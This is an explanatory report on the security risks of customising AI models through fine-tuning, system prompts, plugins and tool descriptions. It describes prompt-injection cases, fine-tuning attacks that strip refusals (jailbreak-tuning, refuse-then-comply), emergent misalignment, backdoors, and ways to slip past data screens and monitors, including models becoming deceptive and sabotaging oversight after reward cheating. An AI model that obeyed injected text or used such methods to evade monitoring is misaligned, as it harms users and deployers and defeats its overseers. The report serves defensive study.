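# Security risks of customising AI systems through fine-tuning, plugins and system prompts

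## What customisation hooks are and who controls them

Companies that train AI models usually let other businesses adapt them. A business can turn a general model into a coding assistant, a tutor or a support agent by training it further, writing standing instructions for it or connecting it to other software. A customisation hook is any supported way to change a deployed model's behaviour without rebuilding it. Hooks create a security risk because they are designed to override the model's defaults, and anyone who gains access to a hook can override them too.

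Customisation hooks resemble what an October 1988 glossary from the US National Computer Security Center called maintenance hooks. The glossary, part of the *Rainbow Books* series of government manuals, defined these as special instructions in software that make it easy to maintain and add features. Such hooks often allow entry "at unusual points or without the usual checks", and the glossary rated them a serious risk if developers do not remove them before the software goes live. It classed them as a type of trap door, or back door, which is a hidden mechanism for bypassing a system's protections.

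On 2 November, twelve days after the glossary's date, a self-copying program called the Internet worm began breaking into machines, eventually thousands of them. One of its ways in was a hook of this kind, which Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, traced to a debugging option in sendmail, the program that routed mail on many Unix systems. Testers used the option to check that mail was arriving at a site, and while it was on, sendmail would accept commands where it normally took only an address. Many vendors and administrators left the option in because the mailer was hard to configure. According to *Sendmail Debug Mode*, an MIT account of the attack, several people had already told Berkeley, which produced the software, that the option was on by default, but the next release still had it on. Berkeley's repaired version shipped with it off, and Spafford suggested requiring the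 administrator's password to turn it on.

The comparison with AI fits in one respect. Both cases involve a legitimate override with too little control over who uses it or for what. The debugging option worked for the worm just as it did for testers, so the worm did not need to break it. A fine-tuning service fails in the same way when it accepts a harmful training file, and so does an assistant when it follows a line that a stranger has inserted into its standing instructions.

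The comparison fails on secrecy. MITRE, the non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, defines a trapdoor as "a hidden piece of code that responds to a special input", but most AI hooks are documented products. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists five ways for customers to start a training job. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023, and thousands of organisations then used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. The 1988 advice to remove the hook before going live is of little use for these products because customers are paying for the hook.

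A provider can still close a customisation hook. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists two closing dates for its fine-tuning service: May 2026 for newcomers, and 6 January 2027 for new training jobs from remaining active customers. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running after that, until OpenAI retires their base models.

### Weights, text and tools

Customisation can act on a model's weights, on the text it reads or on the tools it can call.

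Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine what output follows from a given input. Training sets them, and fine-tuning adjusts them by training on further examples. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the adjustment in an adapter, a small file of extra weights that loads with the model. Customers of a fine-tuning service upload examples and can then use the modified model, usually without seeing its weights. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief, argued that such services bring the risks of closed models nearer to those of models whose weights anyone can download, because further training can erode a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. A change to the weights affects every conversation the modified model has, and reviewers cannot check it by reading it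 as text.

A model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that software converts into numbers. The model predicts the next token in a sequence, adds it to the end and repeats. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider or the deployer (the business that builds the product) places near the start of the sequence, before the conversation. The user's message follows. Tool descriptions also go into this sequence.

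OpenAI has published the exact message format for its gpt-oss models. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The developer message contains the deployer's instructions and tool definitions. Software writes each message as a header naming the role, followed by the content, with special marker tokens in between, and joins the messages into one string. When a tool returns a result, the software adds it to the end as another message, and the model continues from there.

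Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company's programming interface builds a single system prompt from formatting instructions, tool definitions, the deployer's own system prompt and some tool settings, with the tool definitions ahead of the deployer's text. Anthropic charges customers for tool names, descriptions and input specifications as tokens sent to the model. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* put the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude assistant at 16,739 words, with tool definitions as the biggest component.

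Role markers indicate whose text is whose, and providers train models to rank the roles when instructions conflict. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learns the ranking in training, with no separate mechanism to enforce it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a language model draws no inherent line between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it.

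Engineers have fixed this kind of fault before. The security writer Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it to a flaw in the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same channel as voices. In the 1980s, a redesigned switch and a standard, Signaling System 7, gave the signals their own channel, so callers could no longer control the network by whistling into the phone. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker gets the database to run submitted data as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately.

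David C doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix, and he would rather have designers limit what a tricked model can do. His argument depends on how current models process text, so it holds for the products now on sale, though a different design could in principle invalidate it.

Tools are ordinary software functions that a model can call. The deployer supplies each tool's name, description and input specification. To use a tool, the model writes a request in the right format, and a program outside the model runs the function and returns the result as more tokens. A plugin is an installable package that adds tools, instructions or code to an AI product. It customises the model both by giving it new actions, such as reading an account or sending an email, and by putting the plugin author's words into the token sequence.

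A tool's description steers how the model uses it. Anthropic tells developers that detailed descriptions are by far the most important factor in how well tools perform, and that a description should cover when to use the tool and when not to. A hostile tool author can use the same description to steer the model. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to any tool the model can call.

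*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through tools, and identified 284 distinct attacks. It classified each by where the hostile material enters and what triggers it. In 33 attacks, the material was in a tool's description or input specification and took effect when the model chose or called the tool, the largest count for any listed pairing of entry point and trigger. Another 33 used skills, which are folders of written instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads for a task; 22 of those took effect when code ran and 11 on installation, loading or update. Only 13 hid a trigger in weights, adapters or chat templates (files that set out the conversation for the model). According to the review, these figures count published attacks and do not measure how often attacks happen or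 how much damage they do.

### Who holds which hook

The provider trains and serves the model. The deployer builds a product on it and writes the product's instructions. The user talks to the product. A third-party author is someone outside the provider and the deployer who supplies an adapter, plugin, tool or skill. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a provider that runs its own chatbot is also the deployer.

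| Party | Weights | Text | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Trains the base model; decides whether to offer fine-tuning, on which models and to whom | Sets the message format and the top layer of instructions | Supplies built-in tools; decides how others may connect theirs |
| Deployer | Submits training data, or loads an adapter onto a model it runs itself | Writes the product's system prompt; chooses which documents the model reads | Chooses the plugins and sets their permissions |
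| User | Usually nothing | Writes messages and uploads files; in some products, saves standing preferences | In some products, installs plugins or connects accounts |
| Third-party author | Publishes adapters and training datasets | Writes tool descriptions and skill instructions | Writes the code behind the tool and, if hosting it, can change it later |

Control can move from one party to another without much notice. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its platform, but scheduled the feature to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own application code, which also makes them responsible for guarding it. Installing a plugin shifts control less obviously. In the gpt-oss format, a tool's description sits inside the developer message, next to the deployer's own instructions, so a deployer who copies in a stranger's description in effect lets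 the stranger write part of that message.

### Where an attacker can stand

**A customer who misuses his own hook** has an account and uses the service as documented to get a model that does what the provider forbids. Passwords don't stop him, because the account is his. The provider has to judge what he is doing with his access, and may see only a training file. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describe an attacker in the same position, who can only upload data and observe outputs.

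**The supplier of a poisoned component** publishes an adapter, dataset, plugin or skill and waits for someone to install it. Such a component is closer to the 1988 glossary's Trojan horse than to its maintenance hook. The glossary defines a Trojan horse as a useful program with hidden functions that exploit the legitimate permissions of whatever runs it. Checking the component on arrival may not be enough, because some of the tools Truong-Le and colleagues catalogue behave harmlessly during inspection and change after deployment.

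**An outsider who reaches someone else's hook** has no account and no component to offer. The Internet worm's author used sendmail as an outsider. Against an AI product, an outsider might steal the login to the deployer's console or, without breaking in at all, write something that the model will later read, as the job candidate did with the CV.

**An insider** works for the provider or the deployer and has permission to edit the system prompt, the training data or the weights. Because the access is legitimate, a harmful edit looks much like a routine one until somebody reads it. The old remedy is least privilege, which *The Rainbow Books* define as giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. The definition rightly mentions accident and error as well as unauthorised use, because a careless edit to a system prompt can do as much harm as a malicious one.

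Research papers often leave open who the attacker is. Li and colleagues report that work on fine-tuning most commonly assumes an attacker who can add examples to the training data but cannot alter the weights directly. That could be the customer, a dataset's publisher, an employee, or a stranger whose web page was included in the dataset. Such experiments can show what poisoned data does to a model, but not how easily an attacker could insert it, which differs for each of these people.

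### An invented example: the bank assistant

Suppose a bank, the deployer, runs a support assistant on its website. The bank has fine-tuned a provider's model on several thousand old support conversations. Two system prompts come before the customer's message. The provider's contains general rules, and the bank's sets the tone, limits the topics and gives the number to ring about fraud. The assistant uses a plugin the bank wrote to look up balances and recent payments, and another from an outside company to book appointments at branches.

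Each of these hooks carries its own risk. Stanford HAI reported that fine-tuning on even entirely harmless data can weaken refusals to some extent, so without any attack, the bank's assistant might help with a request that the original model would have declined. The bank doesn't control the provider's layer of instructions. If someone at the provider changes it, by mistake or on purpose, the bank's tests from last month no longer describe the assistant its customers are using. In the bank's own layer, an employee with editing rights, or a thief with that employee's login, could replace the fraud number with their own, and worried customers would then ring them instead of the bank.

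The bank wrote the account plugin, but the plugin also returns text written by outsiders, such as the reference that a sender attaches to a payment. A stranger could send a customer one penny with an instruction in that field, and the model would read it the next time the customer asked about recent payments. The appointments plugin is risky because the outside company controls its description. That company, or anyone who had taken over its servers, could reword the description so that the model copies account details into the booking form, without any change to the bank's own code.

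## How fine-tuning removes a model's refusals

Even fine-tuning on the bank's harmless support conversations could weaken its assistant's refusals, because refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does. An attacker can weaken them deliberately with very little data.

### From upload to served model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual steps. The customer prepares a file with one example per line, each a conversation ending in the reply the model should give. The minimum is ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer then uploads the file, picks a base model and starts the job. Training normally goes through the file several times. After each pass, or epoch, the service saves a usable copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and keeps the last three.

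Many providers screen the training file for harmful examples before fine-tuning starts. OpenAI also tests the finished model in 13 categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. A model that passes gets its own ID, and the customer calls it like any other OpenAI model.

During training, software compares the model's predictions with the customer's target replies. For a prompt x and a target reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the supervised loss is the negative log-probability of the reply:

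loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Each term in the loss is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, a token assigned 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token assigned 1% adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all the examples, so tokens with low probabilities have the most influence. The loss is calculated only from the customer's examples, so if none of them contains a refusal, a model that has stopped refusing can score as well as one that still refuses.

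Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, so many jobs train an adapter instead. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced the most familiar kind. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, then B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r × (n_in + n_out) numbers, where r, the rank, is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example width and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that width, training adjusts 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, which is 256 times fewer. For all of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reported training up to 10,000 times fewer. The small file can still have a large effect, because multiplying B by A gives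 a full-sized matrix that can shift every entry in W.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had released in July 2023. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after training and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies with the worst rating.

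Training on ten harmful examples, none of which appeared in the test, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to about 80% with fifty. The researchers got similar results from ten examples with no openly harmful content. None of the screening tools they tried flagged these examples.

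They also trained both models on ordinary public datasets, as an honest customer might. One pass through Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate differs from the one above because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset.) Training on a second collection, Dolly, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 4.5% to 23.9%. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a customer who spot-checks a few kinds of request could easily miss the damage. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with caution, but they did not determine which.

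Later results suggest that the effect of harmless training data varies between models and datasets. Several of the same researchers tested it again in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Training on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but the rate for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B (2024) rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. School maths problems had little effect on either model. In 2026, Li and colleagues still found that harmless samples could compromise safety in models trained to follow instructions, and that the success of attacks depended heavily on the model. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are therefore a poor guide to how any product on sale now would behave, but they do show that a customer can't assume a tuned model is safe because its training file was harmless.

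### Why so few examples are enough

Refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. In the 2024 experiments, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. They then tested the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training and gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they started its replies with a few words of refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words.

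The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can work mainly by changing how replies begin. The researchers compared safety-trained models with their base versions token by token on harmful replies and found the biggest differences in the first few tokens. The usual training methods provide little incentive to change later parts of a reply. People who write example answers for training don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful continuation for the training to penalise.

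Fine-tuning on harmful examples affects these tokens most. The target reply begins with agreement where the model predicts a refusal, so the loss there is high and the update changes the weights substantially. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the attack success rate during training. It rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

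They also tried a training method that keeps the probabilities of the opening tokens close to their original values. Most refusals survived, which is good evidence that the opening matters as much as they thought. The weakness comes from how developers have trained models and may not be permanent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply 2.7 times as strongly, on average, as a standard method.

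### Jailbreak-tuning

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training forbids. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) put jailbreaks into the training data. Each harmful example contained a jailbreak prompt and a compliant answer. After training, the researchers used the same prompt with new harmful requests. The training made the model unusually susceptible to that jailbreak.

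The researchers attacked models from three providers: GPT-4 (2023); GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024); and GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025). They tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro only partially because of cost. The main experiments used 100 harmful examples, which made up 2% of the training data. The training files passed the screening at OpenAI and at Amazon, which hosted the Claude model. Google's Vertex AI service had no such screening.

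Murphy and colleagues scored the results with StrongREJECT, a test of 60 harmful prompts. A judge model checks whether each reply is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is, then gives a score from 0 (useless to the attacker) to 1. The most effective jailbreaks exploited the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse. Fine-tuning on these gave scores of 0.8 or more. Without fine-tuning, several strong jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

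The same small share of plain harmful data had much less effect, bringing GPT-4o to about 0.35. Adding a harmless instruction about writing style to the harmful examples raised that to 0.7 or more. Murphy and colleagues can't fully explain this. They found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in training, though they had few strong prompts to compare.

Because Google did no screening, the researchers could also test a file that was entirely harmful. Compared with the 2% mixture, it made Gemini 1.5 Flash around 50 percentage points more harmful but Gemini 2.0 Flash only 10 to 20 points more, probably because the newer model was already close to the maximum. In several cases, newer models looked more vulnerable than older ones. The researchers tested two open models, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025), with as few as ten harmful examples in 5,000 (0.2%),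 and report that even this could remove refusals almost entirely.

A high StrongREJECT score means that the model is willing to answer and sounds specific, not that its instructions would work, since the test doesn't check whether answers are correct. MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, provides some indirect evidence on correctness. Three of the four OpenAI models that the researchers checked did about as well on it after jailbreak-tuning as before, while GPT-4.1 mini's score fell. The experiments covered only questions and answers, so they don't show how a tuned model would behave as an agent with tools.

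### A defence for the opening tokens, and a deeper attack

If fine-tuning removes a model's refusals by changing the opening tokens of its responses, a provider could have the original model write those tokens. Kazdan, Puri and colleagues built this defence in *No, of Course I Can!* (2026), then built an attack that defeats it.

The defence uses two models. The original model, with its refusals intact, writes the first 15 tokens of each response, usually about a sentence, and the fine-tuned model writes the rest. If the request is harmful, the original model begins to refuse, and the fine-tuned model tends to continue the refusal. The original model begins to answer harmless requests, and the customer still gets the rest of the answer from the fine-tuned model.

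A short piece of probability shows when this works. For a harmful request, let H be a harmful reply and R a reply that opens with a refusal. Then:

P(H) = P(R) × P(H | R) + P(not R) × P(H | not R)

Earlier attacks with harmless-looking data made models unlikely to begin a response with a refusal. The defence makes them begin with one again, which keeps harmful answers rare because a model that starts by refusing is normally very unlikely to go on to give one. Kazdan and colleagues instead made harmful answers more likely after a refusal. Using only harmless requests, they trained models to refuse a request and then fulfil it anyway. A model trained this way can refuse a harmful request and then answer it, so making it begin with a refusal gives little protection.

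Kazdan and colleagues measured each part on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024):

| Training | Opens with a refusal | Harmful reply after a refusal | Harmful reply after another opening | Harmful replies overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87% | 8.7% |
| Harmless data, agreeable openings | 13% | 3% | 86.3% | 56% |
| Harmless data, refusal then compliance | 85.7% | 65% | 87.3% | 56% |
| Openly harmful data | 3.7% | 78% | 97.3% | 96% |

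The columns don't multiply out exactly because the researchers forced the openings when measuring the middle two columns. Even so, both kinds of harmless data led to harmful replies 56% of the time, one by removing the refusal and the other by making it meaningless.

The last row suggests that fine-tuning can damage more than the opening of a reply. Training on openly harmful data also raised the rate of harmful replies after a refusal, from 3.7% to 78%. The defence is therefore weak against such data. In tests on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B (2024) and Mistral-7B (2023), Kazdan and colleagues found that models trained on it gave harmful replies 72% to 84% of the time even with the defence in place. A provider would need to keep such data out by other means.

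The defence cut the success rates of earlier attacks that used harmless data from 37–73% to 10–17% on Llama and Gemma. The new attack still succeeded 29–60% of the time. It also got past a filter on the model's output more often than earlier attacks did, perhaps because the opening refusal led the filter to classify the response as safe.

The researchers then tried the attack on two commercial models from 2024, training each on 1,000 examples at a cost of about $85. The share of harmful replies rose from 8.6% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% on Claude 3 Haiku. They had tested the opening-token defence only on open models, so these figures measure the attack against whatever safeguards the companies had in place. OpenAI paid a $2,000 bounty for the report, and Anthropic acknowledged the vulnerability.

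Those safeguards did stop other attacks. OpenAI blocked the openly harmful training file, and two older attacks that used harmless data left GPT-4o's rate at 6% or less, lower than before training. Ordinary harmless training also lowered the rate, to 4.3%, whereas it had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate sharply in 2023. Kazdan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI moderates fine-tuned models more strictly, in which case the low figures may be weak evidence about the weights themselves.

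The newest commercial model in these attacks, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 and recommends a GPT-6 model as the replacement. The GPT-4.1 family is the newest that OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning, so the experiments covered much of what OpenAI's customers could tune. However, the experiments can't show how a GPT-6 model would respond to the same training.

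### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after training on code with deliberate security flaws, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, also produced it.

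For each field, the researchers generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time, then gave it 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on correct answers did not produce misaligned replies, but training on wrong answers did in every field, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

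Broad misalignment is a different failure from losing refusals, because a misaligned model may do harm even when the user asked for something innocent. Wang and colleagues also studied a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It would help with harmful requests, but it did not show broad misalignment until they trained it on wrong answers.

To find out why, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components. One component was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and its activity rose in the misaligned models. Boosting it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned replies, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced them. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn many personas, including nasty ones, from their original training text. Strengthening a nasty persona lowers the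 loss by making bad advice more probable, but it also makes the persona's other behaviours more likely.

In mixed datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, or once 75% of the code examples were bad. The persona component became more active at 5% bad data, a level at which the behavioural test found nothing. The worrying case for a security team is a supplier who slips wrong but harmless-looking answers into a dataset, because a screen for dangerous content may miss them. The bank's old support conversations are less likely to cause problems. When the researchers trained models on natural human-written data, they found broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned beforehand.

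More recent findings differ on how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The effect appeared only after the model had nearly finished learning the task. In their experiments with medical data, stopping training early prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Choosing an earlier checkpoint might therefore protect an honest customer, but an attacker would have no reason to do so.

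Repairing a misaligned model may be harder than it first looked. Wang and colleagues brought a misaligned GPT-4o back to normal with about 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also reproduced emergent misalignment, but the apparently quick repair largely disappeared once they controlled for the length of the replies. Misalignment scores are also sensitive to how they are measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they vary with the choice of questions, judge and threshold. Together, these results establish that fine-tuning on narrow bad data can cause broad misbehaviour in some models, including GPT-4o, but they don't provide a reliable rate of misbehaviour for any given model and dataset.

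### Reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader (a program or model that scores answers), but no target answers. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The training file for a harmful job may therefore contain no harmful answers to detect, because the harm can come from what the grader rewards.

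Emergent misalignment can happen this way too. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, with graders that rewarded insecure code or wrong answers about health, law and car maintenance. They found significant misalignment in many of these areas. A grader returns only a score, which carries much less information than a written answer, so they suspect that the training draws on something already present in the model. The model sometimes referred to itself as a "bad boy" or another persona in its written reasoning.

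Safety training made more difference in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. A version of o3-mini that OpenAI had trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the standard version, whereas supervised fine-tuning made GPT-4o about equally misaligned with or without earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more when it learns from its own replies. Long training also made the models incoherent, so the team measured misalignment at the last checkpoint before incoherence passed a set limit.

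A faulty grader could cause some of this by accident. When the team trained models to cheat on real coding problems, the models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A customer who relied only on that test would have missed the change.

There is less evidence on defences. *Token Buncher* (2025) reports that harmful reinforcement learning readily gets past defences built for supervised fine-tuning. Few OpenAI customers could have tried it, according to a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, who wrote that the company offered reinforcement learning only on o4-mini (2025) and would shut that model off later in 2026. Anyone with the hardware can run the training on an open model without a provider seeing the prompts or the grader.

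## Detecting malicious fine-tuning jobs

A provider that runs the training itself can look for misuse in the customer's file, the finished model and the conversations people later have with it.

### Three checkpoints

In early 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service screened training data before fine-tuning began and failed any job whose data contained harmful content above a set severity. The customer received a message naming the categories, such as violence or self-harm, and was not charged. This helps an honest customer with a few bad lines in a large file, but it also shows an attacker which categories the filter detected and lets them try again for free.

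A provider can test a model after fine-tuning, as OpenAI does for 13 categories of harm. An attacker can get round a fixed set of test requests by training the model to misbehave only when asked in a particular way. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) found that many maliciously trained models looked fairly safe on standard harmful requests, but gave harmful answers once the requests were reworded to match the attack.

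Monitoring applies filters to the user's messages, the model's replies or both while the model is in use. This is the only stage at which the provider sees what the attacker wants from the model, but the filters have to run on every conversation, so they can't be slow or expensive.

Dataset filters miss harmful examples and flag harmless ones. Egler and colleagues ran their attack files through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. Two files contained material from HelpSteer, a harmless public dataset, and the tool flagged 10.75% of that dataset's examples, including one about why people fear death. It flagged none of the adversarial examples mixed into one of those two files. A filter might also wrongly flag parts of the bank's training file, since some of its old support conversations presumably describe fraud.

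### The limit of pointwise screening

These filters usually work pointwise, meaning they screen each training example or conversation by itself. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that pointwise screening has a limit that a better classifier can't remove.

Their argument is that a model can word a harmless reply in several acceptable ways, and its choice between them can carry a message. Suppose two people agree that an email ending "kind regards" means yes and one ending "best wishes" means no. Someone who reads each email separately will find nothing wrong. Fine-tuning can teach a model a similar code. The model learns to choose between harmless replies according to the answer to a forbidden question, and the customer works out the answer from its choice. The customer can put the forbidden question inside a permitted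 request, because providers allow harmless tasks that involve harmful text, such as translating or summarising it.

A pointwise detector is a function f(x, y) that takes a request x and a reply y and returns "flag" or "pass". In this attack, an honest customer could have got every pair from the original model, so a detector that flags the attacker's pair must also flag the same pair from an honest customer. The evidence is in the pattern across many pairs, but f checks each pair separately. With k usable wordings, each reply can carry up to log₂ k bits, so four wordings can carry two bits, enough to answer a question with four options.

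Davies and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. They generated multiple-choice questions on two prohibited subjects, trained each model on about 1,000 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. Two versions of the attack each produced 99 correct answers on GPT-4o. The researchers then added two monitors of their own, one to detect breaches of OpenAI's rules and the other to detect anything suspicious. The two versions still produced 98 and 84 correct answers.

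The test doesn't show that anyone can extract long instructions this way. Spelling out one letter takes nearly five bits, so at two bits per reply a paragraph of 500 letters would need more than a thousand replies. Davies and colleagues sketch an extension to free text but don't test it, and they say other attacks are more practical. They also gave the model training questions similar to the test questions, with known answers.

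Their argument applies only to detectors that examine one item at a time. A detector that compared many examples might find the pattern. The researchers showed that an attacker can make the pattern fainter, but they didn't test such a detector, so whether it would work is unknown. Screening can also fail in more ordinary ways. In October, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that a Claude model, given a screen similar to Anthropic's own to practise against, wrote training data that passed the screen and still misaligned a small research model.

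### Encoded data and probes

Attackers can also encode the harmful part of a training file. Li and colleagues report that an attack of this kind on GPT-4 got past data screening, safety examples added to the training set, tests of the finished model and filters on its output.

Encoded text at least looks odd. When Davies and colleagues tried two such attacks on GPT-4o, their monitors cut the number of correct answers out of 100 from 77 to 21 for one attack and from 92 to 30 for the other. But a monitor that reads only text still has to recognise each new encoding as suspicious. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's internals instead.

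As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads them. If h stands for the activations at the last token of the input, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The provider treats anything above a chosen threshold as harmful. A model that can answer an encoded request has in some sense understood it, so its activations may reveal a meaning that the text hides.

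Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (2024), some on harmless datasets and some on encoded harmful ones. They trained one probe on activations from several copies and held out three encodings for testing. The table shows the share of encoded harmful requests that each monitor classified correctly, as a range across encodings.

| Monitor | Encodings in the probe's training | New encodings |
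|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8–99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model checking its own input | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% |
| Separate Claude model from 2024 | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0–0.2% |

The Claude monitor had instructions to watch for encoded messages. It caught every request in five of the seven encodings but missed more than half in another, so a provider that had tested it only on some of those five would have trusted it too much. The probe did poorly on new encodings when trained only on plain text, but adding a single family of encodings to its training data improved it sharply.

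Youstra and colleagues describe the probe's false positive rates as low to moderate. They did not test it against attackers who knew about it, or against the method of Davies and colleagues. The probe judges each request by itself, but it uses the model's activations as well as the text, so the argument about identical pairs doesn't rule it out. A model that chooses its wording according to a forbidden answer has to work out that answer first, and the activations might show this.

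### The auditing agent

Egler and colleagues gave an AI agent the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it how dangerous the fine-tuning job was. Unlike a fixed test, the agent could adapt how it tested the model to what it found in the file.

They reproduced eight attacks through OpenAI's service, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two used harmless examples to train the model to stop refusing when given a particular system prompt, and one of these was the refuse-then-comply attack by Kazdan and colleagues. Two more used encoded data. One mixed 1% adversarial examples into harmless data. Another used the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment, and another used the same code with a backdoor, so that the bad behaviour appeared only with a trigger. The last attack trained a model on number sequences generated by a misaligned model, which can pass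 on the misalignment even though the numbers look meaningless.

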